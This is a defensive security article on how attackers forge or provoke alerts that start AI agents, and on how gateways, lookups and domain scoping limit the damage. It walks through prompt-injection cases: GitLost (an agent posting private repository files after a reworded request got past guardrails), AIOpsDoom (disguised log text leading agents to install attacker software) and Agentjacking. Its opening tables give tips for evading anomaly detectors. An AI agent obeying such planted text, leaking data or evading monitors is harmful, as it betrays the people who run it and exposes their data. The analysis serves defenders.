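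| Time of day | Alerts at an hour when the monitor is usually quiet, or exactly two minutes apart | Wait for a busy hour and vary the gaps |
| Source address | An address the monitor has never used | Send from the monitor's own network, if possible |
| Payload structure | An extra field, or a description ten times the usual length | Copy an old alert and change a few words |
| Resources | "search-index" in a payments alert | Name only components that the monitor has named before |
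| One key's share of all triggers | A jump from 10% to 60% | Send few alerts |
| Failed signatures | Hundreds in a minute | Nothing to avoid, because the thief's signatures are valid |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of these measurements for applications built on language models, including request sizes, unexpected fields, suspiciously regular timing and the share of requests that comes from one key. It is a position paper and doesn't test how many attacks the measurements would catch.

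Failed signature checks reveal senders who don't have the key. A sudden rise in failures can also mean that a genuine monitor is still signing with the old key after it was replaced, which is urgent because none of the monitor's alerts are getting through.

If a thief has the key, the resources named in a trigger are probably the most useful thing to measure. The false "pay-418" alert in the previous section named the search index, which this monitor had never named before, so a detector would have flagged it. The detector would also flag the first genuine alert about any new component.

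### Building a baseline, and staying inside it

The shop needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, to recognise unusual triggers. It could log every trigger for a month and then set a threshold for each measurement, such as the description length that 99% of genuine alerts stay below. Each key should have its own baseline and thresholds, because the payments key sends only six alerts a day, and a change in those would be invisible among hundreds from the website.

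For rates, a standard formula gives a rough threshold. If alerts arrive independently at an average of λ per hour, the chance of exactly k alerts in an hour is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Six alerts a day is an average of λ = 0.25 per hour. The chance of three or more alerts in an hour is then about 0.2%, so a warning set at three would go off by chance about every 19 days, and one set at four about every ten months. Real alerts come in clusters, because one failing database can set off several alarms, so both warnings would go off more often than the formula predicts.

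These thresholds would catch a flood of false alerts, but a thief can easily stay below them by sending only a few. One false alert a day raises the monitor's average from six to seven. By the same formula, the monitor sends seven or more alerts on 39% of ordinary days, so the daily count is almost no help in detecting the forgery. A single false alert may be enough to occupy the agent during an intrusion. The thief needs to see only one genuine alert to imitate the monitor's format and vocabulary, and the settings file that contained the key may supply any other details needed.

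The thief can also shift the baseline, because detectors often relearn what is normal as businesses grow and systems change. Suppose the detector warns when a week's alerts exceed one and a half times the previous week's. If the monitor sends 42 alerts in a normal week, the thief can add false ones until the total reaches 63. The next week's limit is then 94, and by the fourth week the thief can bring the total to about 210 without a warning. *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) described this as a "statistical poisoning attack" on intrusion detectors. The shop can prevent it by having a person approve each new baseline, or by training the detector only on alerts that the shop has confirmed with the monitor.

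*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a similarly restrained attacker, who makes small changes to some of the telemetry until harmless activity looks malicious. A parameter limits the size of each change. The paper also assumes that at least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy, which gives the defender something to compare the altered data with.

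### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings if forgeries are rare. A large company might receive 2,000 triggers a day, two of them forged. A detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine triggers would raise about 20 false warnings a day and about two correct ones.

| | Triggers a day | Warnings a day |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 2 | 1.8 |
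| Genuine | 1,998 | 20.0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 21.8 |

Only 1.8 of the 21.8 warnings are right, or about 8%. In general, with f for the share of triggers that are forged, d for the detection rate and a for the false alarm rate:

P(forged, given a warning) = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

These numbers are invented, but the result depends only on the rates, not on the company's size. A better detection rate hardly helps, since only 9% of warnings would be right even if the detector caught every forgery. To make half of them right at the original detection rate, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for this reason that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The fallacy is to judge the detector by its 90% detection rate and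 ignore how rare attacks are.

Two forgeries a day is also a high estimate. With one a month, the company would get about 600 false warnings for every 0.9 true ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that security analysts already process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Those figures cover security alerts of every kind, and forged triggers are presumably much rarer.

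If the ingestion point blocked every flagged trigger, the company would lose 20 genuine alerts a day, and unusual alerts are often the important ones. If a person spent five minutes on each warning instead, that would take nearly two hours a day, and after weeks of false warnings the person would probably stop looking closely. An attacker can encourage this inattention. Patton and colleagues describe an attacker who repeats a harmless activity until the administrator dismisses it as a false alarm, then uses the same activity in a real attack.

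A warning is therefore a good reason to check a trigger in some other way, but not to reject it. A program can check it automatically if the monitor records its alerts.

### Asking the source

The receiver can look up an alert in the monitor's own records to confirm that the monitor sent it, rather than judging whether the alert looks genuine. The receiver then uses the trigger only to find the matching record. Many triggers already contain a suitable identifier. For example, Anthropic's sample call for starting a routine includes the alert number SEN-4521 from Sentry, a tool that collects software errors.

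For the shop, the check could work like this:

1. The gateway verifies the signature and reads only the name of the monitor and the alert's identifier.
2. It finds the monitor's address in its own settings and logs in there with a separate, read-only credential. It must never use an address from the payload, or the thief could supply a fake monitor that confirms everything.
3. It asks for the alert. If the monitor has no such alert, the gateway tries again for a few seconds in case the record is late, and then stops and tells an engineer.
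4. It confirms that the alert is recent, still open and hasn't already started a run.
5. It gives the agent the text from the monitor's record and discards the payload.

The last step prevents a thief who cites a real alert from attaching a false description or instructions to it. The gateway has to do all this before it calls Anthropic, whose service doesn't parse the text it receives. The owner could instead write "look up this alert first" into the routine's saved prompt, but then the check would happen only after the run had started and Claude had read the thief's text.

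This check is much stronger than a baseline because even an unusual genuine alert has a record. If the lookup failed for one genuine trigger in 10,000, the company above would get 0.2 false warnings a day. Both forgeries would also fail the lookup, so about 91% of the warnings would be right. Patton and colleagues proposed the same idea earlier, recommending that intrusion detectors check whether a suspicious packet belonged to a real connection instead of judging the packet alone.

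Routine lookups add modest load and delay. At 2,000 triggers a day, the gateway makes about one query every 43 seconds, and each one delays the agent by perhaps a second. But somebody has to write and maintain the lookup for each monitoring tool, and some simple tools keep no record to query. Each lookup also needs its own credential, which can leak, though a read-only one can't create alerts.

It is harder to decide what to do when the monitor doesn't answer. If the gateway starts the agent anyway, an attacker can bypass the check by overloading the monitor's lookup service. If the gateway blocks the trigger, the shop may lose the agent during a major outage, when the agent is most needed. A reasonable compromise is to hold the trigger, keep retrying and page an engineer. For an agent that can only read data, some companies may prefer to start the run and mark its report as unconfirmed.

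The same lookup can find missing alerts. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events a client sent with the events that arrived, since a difference can mean loss or tampering. If the gateway fetches the monitor's list of open alerts every minute, it would detect a genuine "pay-418" that the ingestion point had discarded because a thief used the number first. The shop could also drop the webhook and start the agent directly from the list. This would delay the agent by up to a minute, but there would be no webhook key to steal.

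Some forgeries pass the lookup:

- An attacker who controls the monitor, or an account that can create alerts in it, can put a false alert in its records. The lookup will find it.
- A thief can point to a genuine open alert about something trivial. The agent then investigates a real fault, but the thief has chosen when.
- A genuine alert about a fault that the attacker caused also passes, because the monitor really did send it.

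The gateway protects the agent only if nobody can bypass it. With AWS DevOps Agent, the shop should keep the AWS secret in the gateway and give each monitor a different key that works only at the gateway, so that a key stolen from a monitor can't be used at AWS's own address.

### Experiments with manipulated signals

No published experiment appears to test baselines or lookups against forged triggers sent to AI agents. The closest research alters the records that a language model reads after it has started work.

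*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker who has no credentials and can only send traffic to a company's public services. Text from that traffic ends up in security logs, which a language model reads to label events, summarise incidents or recommend a response. The attack succeeds if the model labels an attack as harmless, leaves it out of the summary or recommends doing nothing. The model can't run commands, so all the damage comes from bad advice. Checking who sent the logs wouldn't help, because the company's own systems wrote them.

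*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment with agents that do have such power. Crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, and agents that read it compromised the server clusters they managed. A filter that used the telemetry's structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. This result is encouraging for receivers that accept only known fields and strip the rest, but someone who has stolen the key can still put a false report in ordinary fields.

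The best evidence for checking claims against a separate record comes from *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs how an intrusion unfolded after the attacker has deleted or falsified some of the logs. A language model suggests each missing step, and an ordinary program then looks for matching identifiers, such as network addresses and ports, in records the attacker didn't touch. Steps without a match add to a running penalty. When the penalty passes a limit based on the 99th percentile for harmless activity, the system stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

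Zhao and colleagues tested it on three public datasets and 40 attack traces of their own. It reduced the rate of hallucinated attack paths from 61.5% to 6.4%. When they deleted 70% of the logs in a targeted way, it found less of each attack, but its precision stayed above 84%. In 95.7% of those investigations, it stopped safely instead of inventing a chain of events. These results depend on at least one independent record surviving. The lookup also depends on an independent record, so it fails if the thief can also write to the monitor's records.

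### Floods

An attacker can also send enough false alerts to crowd out the genuine ones. In 2001, Patton and colleagues wrote a program that could set off almost every rule in Snort, a popular intrusion detector, and warned that the noise could hide a real attack. They also described Stick, an independent tool that produced 450 false attacks from random addresses within two seconds. Stick mainly overloaded the detector.

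A flood aimed at an AI agent can be far smaller, because the services that run agents limit how many jobs they start. A Claude Code routine's hourly limit adds up to 720 messages a day, which Stick could have sent in just over three seconds.

When a thief with a stolen token has used up a routine's 30 starts, Anthropic answers the monitor's next alert with error code 429 and a header giving the time the limit resets. If the monitor doesn't try again, the alert is lost. The owner can't start the routine by hand either, because the "Run now" button counts towards the same 30.

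Anthropic also allows at most 100 API starts an hour for the whole account. A thief with one stolen token can use 30 of them, and a thief with four can use all 100, shutting out every routine on the account, including those whose tokens are safe. Anthropic separately caps the number of routine runs an account can start each day.

AWS's deduplication doesn't stop a flood, because an attacker with a stolen key can give each alert a new identifier and timestamp. Three false alerts that differ enough to get past triage still fill the agent's three default slots.

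AWS's *Public preview pricing and limits* gave each account 20 hours of investigations a month during the free public preview. Three investigations running at once would use that up in 6 hours and 40 minutes, so a flood of triggers that began at midnight could have disabled the agent for the rest of the month before anybody arrived at work. The limit matters less now. AWS's guide to controlling costs shows a limit of 20 hours a month during the two-month free trial and none afterwards. Even trial customers may be billed rather than cut off, since AWS's pricing page says they pay the normal rate for anything beyond the trial's 20 hours.

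Without a monthly limit, the flood costs money for as long as it lasts. Suppose it runs from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning, which is 62 hours, and keeps all three places busy. At AWS's current price of $0.0083 per agent-second, and on the same assumption about agent time as in the first section, the shop would pay:

3 × 62 × 3,600 × $0.0083 ≈ $5,558

Security researchers call an attack that runs up the victim's bill "denial of wallet". Kelly, Glavin and Barrett described it in 2021 for cloud services that charge by use, and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) extends the idea to agents that call tools.

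AWS offers no setting that caps a customer's usage, and recommends budget alerts instead. In its example, a customer with a monthly budget of $100 gets an alert when spending reaches $80. The weekend flood would pass that amount in about 54 minutes, but the alert doesn't stop the agent, so somebody has to read it and act. The shop could ask AWS for more simultaneous investigations to make the agent harder to block, but this would also raise the maximum bill. Ten investigations running at once for a full day would cost about $7,170.

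The gateway can limit the damage by setting its own quota for each key. If all three monitors start the same Claude Code routine, for example, the gateway could allow each monitor ten starts an hour. A thief with the search monitor's key could then use up the search quota but not the payments quota. The gateway should count a trigger against the quota only after confirming it with the monitor, so that false alerts don't use up the quota for genuine ones.

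A flood of false alerts could also overload the lookup if each one caused a new query. The gateway can avoid this by fetching the list of open alerts once a minute and comparing all new triggers with it. That takes 1,440 queries a day for each monitor, no matter how many false alerts the thief sends.

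## Why does domain scoping limit the damage?

A quota for each key stops a thief who has the search monitor's key from using up the agent starts allotted to the payments monitor. Domain scoping applies the same idea to the systems and data an agent can reach. A domain here is the set of systems, repositories or data that one source of triggers may send an agent to investigate, not an internet domain name. The shop's three domains are payments, search and the website.

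An agent started by the website monitor can only look at the website. Scoping doesn't make forgery any harder, so someone who steals the monitor's key can still sign false alerts and start that agent, but they can't use it to reach the payments system.

### The two bindings

The receiver must derive the domain from the key that verified the message, never from the payload (the key binding). The agent that starts must hold permissions for that domain only (the permission binding).

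A receiver can implement the key binding with a table that lists a key and an agent for each address:

```
entry = table[request.address]                  # for example /alerts/website
if not valid(request, entry.key): reject
start(entry.agent, request.body)                # the website agent, whatever the body says
```

The thief can send a request to any address, including /alerts/payments. But the receiver checks the signature on that request against the payments key, and the thief has only the website key.

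A programmer can easily break this binding by accident. For example, AWS's alert format has a "service" field, and a programmer might verify the signature and then use that field to choose the agent. This works with honest monitors, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake. A verification function that returns only "valid" or "invalid" makes the mistake more likely, because the programmer has to get the domain from somewhere else. A safer function returns the name of the key's domain.

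Each agent's permissions can be limited to its domain only if the agent has its own login and other systems enforce the limits. For example, the payments database should reject requests from the website agent. A line in the agent's prompt such as "only examine the website" isn't enough, because text in an alert may cause the model to ignore it.

### What a thief of the website key can do

Suppose the thief signs this alert with the website key:

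```
{"incidentId":"web-902","service":"payments","title":"Checkout pages failing","affectedResources":["payments-db"]}
```

What happens next depends on which bindings the shop has in place:

| Key binding | Permission binding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The website agent starts and can't open payments-db |
| No | Yes | The payments agent starts, with access to payments data |
| Yes | No | The website agent starts and reads payments data |
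| No | No | The thief chooses the agent, and any agent can read anything |

Limiting each agent's permissions hardly helps unless each key is also bound to the agents it may start. Otherwise, someone who steals the website key can use it to start the payments agent and do as much damage as they could with the payments key.

If only the permission binding is missing, the receiver's log looks normal because it shows the website key starting the website agent. The thief can then get the agent to read the payments logs without prompt injection, because the alert names payments-db and the agent's job is to follow a fault into the systems behind it.

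An outsider can steal what the agent has read only if the agent has a way to pass it on, such as a public comment or a tool that can send data elsewhere. Without one, the outsider can still waste the agent's time and mislead the people who read its reports.

### One token for one task

Each Claude Code token is tied to one routine, or saved task. Each routine has its own address, and Anthropic rejects a request if the token doesn't match the routine in that address, whatever the alert's text contains. A thief also can't use the token to see what Claude found.

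Some credentials that start an agent are less limited. For example, an outside program that starts a GitHub workflow with a "repository_dispatch" event needs a token that can write to the repository's contents. Someone who steals that token can change the code directly, without using the agent.

The routine's owner sets the permission binding. According to Anthropic, what a run can reach depends on the repositories, connectors and cloud environment the owner selects. Connectors link Claude to services such as Slack and the issue tracker Linear. A new routine includes all of the owner's connectors by default, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. If the shop's engineer has connected a payments tool for their own use, a new website routine can use it too unless the engineer removes it from the routine.

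The environment sets which internet addresses a run can contact and supplies settings such as passwords. By default, a run can contact only a list of common development sites, including package registries and cloud providers' interfaces, but a thief could presumably have data sent to their own account at one of those providers. The list doesn't restrict connectors, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Two routines that share an environment also share its settings, so a payments password stored there is available to the website routine.

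Claude's commits also carry the owner's GitHub identity, and its Slack messages come from the owner's account. GitHub's branch protection rules can stop Claude from pushing to important branches, but on Anthropic's infrastructure they don't block a push if the owner can bypass them. An administrator's routine therefore needs more care than a junior developer's.

### Agent Spaces

AWS describes an Agent Space as the primary security boundary of its DevOps Agent. Each space has its own configuration and permissions, and defines which AWS accounts, resources and outside tools the agent can use. An AWS account is a container for a company's cloud resources, and one company may have hundreds.

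According to AWS's guidance on running the agent in production, each space also gets its own webhook address. The address determines which space receives an alert, so the payload doesn't need to specify one. A shop with three spaces can test whether a secret works only for its own space by signing a harmless alert with the website's secret and sending it to the payments address, which should reject it.

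Inside a space, the permission binding depends on roles, the sets of permissions that the agent takes on when it queries an account. The primary role covers the account that contains the space and gives access to secondary roles, each of which covers one other account. If the shop adds its payments account to the website's space, any agent that an alert starts there can reach payments data. A third kind of role controls what people can see in the agent's web app. AWS recommends giving the agent only the read-only permissions that an investigation needs.

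Domain scoping is easiest if each service already has its own AWS account. If payments, search and the website share one account, the shop has to write roles that allow access to some of the account's resources and exclude others, and update those roles as the systems change.

Separate spaces also make it harder for a thief to block the investigation of a payments alarm, because each space has its own three investigation slots. A thief with the website key can fill only the website's slots, so the payments agent stays available. Claude Code routines are less independent because all of an owner's routines share one subscription allowance, so a thief who uses it up with website runs can also stop the payments routine.

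Some connections to outside tools are shared between spaces. A customer registers GitHub once for the whole AWS account, and each space then selects the repositories it needs. The security guide describes the same setup for GitLab, Slack, Dynatrace, ServiceNow, Datadog, New Relic and Splunk. The production advice is instead for customers to connect Datadog, New Relic and Splunk directly to a space with their own keys, so it is worth checking how the console handles these three.

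With a shared registration, AWS's settings keep the website's space out of the payments repository. If somebody selects the payments repository for the website's space by mistake, GitHub won't block access, because the registration covers both repositories. The shop can reduce this risk by putting the payments space in a separate AWS account, which has its own registrations, and giving each registration access only to the repositories its spaces need.

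### Comparing the payload with the key

A receiver can also check that the domain in the payload matches the key's domain, much as the Agent Status Protocol of Gosmar and colleagues requires for agents' status reports. The alert about "payments" sent with the website key would fail this check before any agent started.

A mismatch is a useful warning, because it means somebody has misconfigured a monitor or is trying to use a stolen key elsewhere. But the check can also reject a genuine alert, such as when the website's monitor correctly reports a slow payments component. For triggers, the shop could check only the field that names the sender's service and let the alert list any affected resources.

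The protocol also shows how to make exceptions. A guardrail, a program that screens an agent's output, can be allowed to quarantine other agents. A peer can report a problem with an agent, but its report appears beside the agent's own report and doesn't replace it. The server records which credential made each claim. A shop with one central monitor for all three services might want a similar exception, but a key that can start any agent would undo the scoping. Three keys are better only if the shop stores them separately, since a thief who copies a settings file gets every key in it.

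The draft is a version 0.1 proposal that no standards body backs, and it doesn't specify how to issue, limit or revoke the credentials the rule depends on.

### A weekend with a stolen token

Suppose a thief steals a Claude Code token on Friday at 18:00 and the shop revokes it on Monday at 09:00, which gives the thief 63 hours. No token can start every routine, but it is useful to imagine one for comparison. The table applies Anthropic's hourly limits for a single routine and for a whole account:

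| | Token for one routine | Imaginary key for every routine |
|---|---|---|
| Starts per hour | 30 | 100 |
| Starts in 63 hours | 63 × 30 = 1,890 | 63 × 100 = 6,300 |
| Data within reach | What that routine can reach | What any routine on the account can reach |

These are maximums. The thief would need at least four routines to reach 100 starts an hour, so a shop with three could face at most 63 × 90 = 5,670 starts. The owner's subscription allowance could run out before the thief reached that number.

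By this count, scoping reduces the thief's runs by a factor of about three, but its greater value is in restricting what data those runs can reach. A thief who wants payments data may need only one run to get it, which no hourly limit will prevent. If the website token can't reach payments data, none of the 1,890 runs will expose it.

Scoping also makes the safety of the payments data depend on fewer keys. Suppose the chance that a key leaks in a given year is 10% for the website, 3% for search and 1% for payments. These figures are invented, but a public website is likely to be the easiest of the three to break into. With both bindings in place, only the payments key gives access to payments data, so the chance of exposure is 1%. If any key can reach everything, and the leaks are independent, the chance is:

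1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 13.6%

The shop could protect its payments monitor perfectly and still face a risk of nearly 13%, because of the other two keys.

### GitLost

The security company Noma demonstrated in July 2026 what can happen without the permission binding. Its target was GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets developers describe a job in plain English and has an AI agent carry it out when something happens in a repository. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with this configuration:

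- It started when somebody assigned an issue, which is a bug report or request, to a person.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- It could post a comment in reply.
- It could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The attack began with an issue in a public repository, where anyone can open one. It looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting, but it also included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. An automatic rule assigned the issue, and the assignment started the agent. The agent fetched the README files, which introduce a project, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

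The GitLost attacker needed no key and forged nothing, since GitHub really did send the event. The damage came from a scoping failure, because a public repository's issue tracker should only be able to send an agent to that repository, and this agent could read far more. Levi told SC Media that the danger lay in giving one agent access to many repositories while it took its input from a public one (*'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*).

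Noma attacked only its own repositories, so GitLost shows that the leak is possible but not how many companies were exposed. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts much of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* supports Expert Insights, because it says the agent's reading tools can access only the current repository and public ones by default, and a developer has to add a token or an app to let them read other private repositories. Noma's workflow presumably had one. Even so, GitHub's guardrails should have made the model refuse, and Levi got past them by rewording the request.

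GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, had already warned that a prompt-injected agent could leak secrets by hiding them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's product page also warns against giving one agent access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Noma's workflow combined all three. Without the added access to private repositories, the same issue could only have made the agent publish text that was already public.

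GitHub's response to GitLost was limited. SiliconANGLE reported in *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) that the company knew Noma was going to publish. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub didn't reply to questions from The Register and hadn't added the documentation note Noma proposed to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October. In *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, Rojas (2026) mentions new enclaves that should prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, but he doesn't connect them with GitLost or report any tests.

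A team can already close this gap itself with GitHub's "allowed-repos: current" setting, which limits the agent's reading tools to the workflow's own repository. Leaving out the extra token is even better, because GitHub's servers will then refuse requests for private code even if the setting is wrong. A team that needs an agent to read several private repositories can create a separate workflow that the public can't start.

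### Storm-0558

A 2023 break-in at Microsoft, which involved no AI agent, shows the damage that a missing key binding can do. Microsoft's login services sign tokens that identify users to its other services. They used one set of keys for consumer accounts and another for companies and governments. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a consumer key from 2016 and used it to sign tokens in the names of enterprise users, and Microsoft's enterprise email service accepted them.

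Microsoft explained the mistake in September 2023. In 2018 it had begun publishing both sets of keys in one place. The code it gave its developers verified signatures but didn't check whether a key was valid for the kind of account in the token. The email developers assumed the code made that check. Their service therefore confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed the token, then used the token's contents to decide whose mailbox to open. The shop would make the same mistake if it accepted a signature from any of its three keys and read the domain from the payload.

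The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the key had been stolen. Microsoft had separated its keys correctly, so a check in the email service would have confined the thief to consumer accounts even though nobody knew about the theft.

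### When the cause is in another domain

Domain scoping can hide the cause of a fault from an agent when the fault starts outside its domain. If the shop's checkout pages fail because the payments database has run out of connections, an agent that can see only the website won't find the cause. AWS warns that the agent may miss the root cause entirely if its space leaves out a critical account. A space that is too broad also makes the agent perform worse, because it has to consider more possible causes.

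AWS suggests matching each space to one team's on-call duties. In its example, an online store has one space for the three accounts that run the live site and another for development and testing. AWS recommends a single space for services that depend closely on one another and share an on-call team. It also advises starting with a narrow scope, running test investigations, and adding accounts if the agent lacks context.

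This is sensible advice for finding faults, but it doesn't cover stolen trigger keys. The shop is small and probably has one engineer on call for everything, so by AWS's rule it would have a single space. The website key would then give access to payments data. I would rather lose some accuracy than accept that, and the loss can be fairly small.

The website agent can have access to the payments system's measurements without seeing its records. These measurements, such as error rates, response times and the number of open database connections, contain no card numbers or customer names. In AWS's checkout example, a connection pool at 94% of capacity was the clue to the cause, and a website agent with access to only that figure could have reported that the problem was in the database. AWS similarly recommends that large companies give each application's space read-only access to the shared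 accounts it depends on.

If measurements aren't enough, a person can approve a wider search:

1. The website agent reports that the trail leads to payments-db and stops.
2. The gateway sends the on-call engineer the name of the resource, the period in question and the key that started the run.
3. If the engineer agrees, they start the payments agent by hand.
4. The payments agent reports to people who are allowed to see payments data.

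Using a separate payments agent is safer than giving the website agent temporary access to payments, because the website agent has already read the thief's text. The payments agent should receive only the resource's name and the period, since a summary by the website agent could pass on instructions from the false alert. The approval must also come from outside the run. In Anthropic's routines, for example, the saved prompt that a trigger starts can't count as consent to anything Claude does during the run.

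Under AWS's advice, widening the scope means changing the space's configuration, and the change lasts until somebody reverses it. Starting a second investigation in the payments space leaves both boundaries as they were, but it is slower because somebody has to wake up and read the request. If most website investigations stop at the same boundary, the shop has probably drawn it in the wrong place.

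### What remains open inside a domain

Scoping protects payments data from a thief who has the website or search key, but not from one who has the payments key. A thief with the payments key can still choose what the payments agent examines and when, fill its three places, and put text in front of the model. The shop should therefore put most of its effort into protecting that key. It can also give runs started by an alert fewer permissions than runs started by an engineer. For example, alert-started runs could read error messages but not customer records.

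The boundary may also have gaps that don't appear in any list of permissions. The website's repository quite likely contains a forgotten payments password, given how many secrets GitGuardian found in internal code. A Claude Code run that can execute shell commands could find and use it, if the environment lets the run reach the payments system. Website logs can contain customers' email addresses, and a shared log store may hold all three services' records. Before relying on the boundary, the shop should log in as the website agent and try to open payments data.

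Custom tools need the same test. AWS lets customers connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. AWS warns that these tools may lack the controls of its built-in ones and tells customers to ensure the tools are read-only. A custom tool that logs in to every database with one administrator's password gives the website agent access to payments, even if the agent's role doesn't allow it.

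The gateway is the largest remaining target, because it holds the keys for every domain and decides which agent to start. An attacker who controls it can bypass the key binding. The permission binding still limits each agent to its own domain, but the attacker can start all three.

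## Can an attacker still choose the subject when every signature is valid?

Suppose the shop's signing keys are safe, its gateway confirms every alert with the monitor that sent it, and each agent can reach only its own domain. An attacker can still start the website agent by requesting a few hundred product pages that don't exist, because the website's monitor will send a genuine alert about the errors.

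A signature identifies the sender of an alert, not the person who caused the event. Anyone who can make a public website fail, open an issue in a public repository or submit an error report can therefore trigger a validly signed alert.

### Choosing the subject and taking over the agent

By causing the errors, the attacker chooses what the agent examines and when. That may be enough if the attacker only wants to keep the agent and the on-call engineer busy with the website. Another attacker might also plant text where the agent will read it, hoping to make the agent do something harmful, such as install software. The two attacks need different defences. Filtering out all the attacker's text could prevent the second attack, but the errors would still send the agent to the website.

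An attacker without a signing key has fewer subjects to choose from than one who has stolen a key and can report a fault in any component. Without a key, the attacker has to make something fail, and outsiders can mostly reach only public pages, search, login and checkout. The attacker's requests also leave traces, so the agent may discover the attack that the attacker wanted it to overlook.

Setting off an alarm can be very cheap, however. If the alarm goes off at 100 errors a minute, one computer can send enough bad requests in about a second. A percentage threshold doesn't necessarily help. If R honest requests arrive each minute and all succeed, and the alarm goes off when a share s of all requests fails, the attacker needs this many bad requests a minute:

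x = s × R / (1 − s)

With 1,000 honest requests and a threshold of 5%, that is only 53.

The shop can make this harder by having its monitor place a test order every minute and starting the agent only when the test orders fail. Requests for missing pages wouldn't affect those orders, so the attacker would have to break the checkout. Test orders can miss a fault that affects only some customers, so the shop should also keep the error count, perhaps using it to alert a person rather than to start the agent.

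### When the attack sets off the alert

The most detailed test of attacker-caused alerts is in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2025 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues that was accepted for USENIX Security 2026. AIOps is short for AI for IT operations. This test appears to be the telemetry experiment that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence.

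The attack tool AIOpsDoom needs access only to the target's public pages. It sends faulty requests that contain a short text. Software often records what a visitor sent when a request fails, so some of the text ends up in the logs. The same requests push the error count over the alarm's threshold, which starts the agent. The text contains a false explanation of the errors and a harmful repair that fits the explanation.

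Pasquini and colleagues used three demonstration applications with no real faults: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The alarm went off after more than 100 errors in a minute. They combined the applications with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from an attacker's source, returning to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 set-ups five times, for 180 runs.

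In 90% of the runs, the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. A recommendation counted as a success even though a person might have rejected it. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes, but with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The paper's breakdown lists 20 failed runs, but a 90% success rate implies 18, so the actual rate may be 89%.

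The attack succeeded in 96% of runs with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Both models were old by late 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The attack succeeded least often on the hotel site, at 82%, because only the requested web addresses reached the agent's data, and encoding them garbled the text.

Disguising the text as a diagnosis made a much bigger difference. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the disguised text with ten standard prompt injections, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions, none worked, even in the set-up they considered easiest for the attacker. The agent identified the injection as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and ignored it in 42.9%. Two prompt-injection detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, missed the disguised text every time, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught it 15% of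 the time.

The failed injections show that an attacker can choose the subject of an agent's work without taking over the agent. The agent resisted every injection but still spent its time on errors the researchers had caused.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested agents that ran on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the more resistant agent design running GPT-4.1. Protecting the ingestion point therefore doesn't protect an agent that later reads the same logs for another reason.

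### Error reports from anyone

Companies also collect errors from their customers' browsers. With Sentry, the error-collecting tool in Anthropic's sample call, browsers send these reports to a DSN, an address that includes a public key. The browser needs the DSN, so the company puts it in the code of its web pages, where any visitor can read it.

A DSN is in effect a bearer token that the company gives to everyone. Sentry uses it to decide which project a report belongs to. It lets the holder submit reports but not read them, and it doesn't prove that the reporter is a customer or that any error took place. Replacing the DSN or signing the reports wouldn't help, because the browser would need the new DSN or the signing key, and every visitor could copy it. The company can at least collect its servers' errors in a separate project and keep that project's DSN on the servers. Strangers then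 can't submit server errors directly, although a real server error may still contain text from a visitor.

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated an attack it calls Agentjacking in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The researchers submitted a fake error report containing a command disguised as Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to look into recent errors, the agent read the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command in the demonstration installed a test package that Tenet controlled. A real attacker could have used it to steal passwords and access keys.

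News reports have repeated three of Tenet's figures, often without explaining what they count:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a DSN that would accept false reports | Whether they use an agent that reads the reports |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a planted report | How many agents read one |
| 85% | Successful attempts in controlled tests | Which agents and instructions the tests covered |

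Tenet found that the 2,388 organisations were exposed, which doesn't mean it broke into them. The second figure is a number of agents according to Tenet, but a number of organisations according to Hackread and TechSpective (2026).

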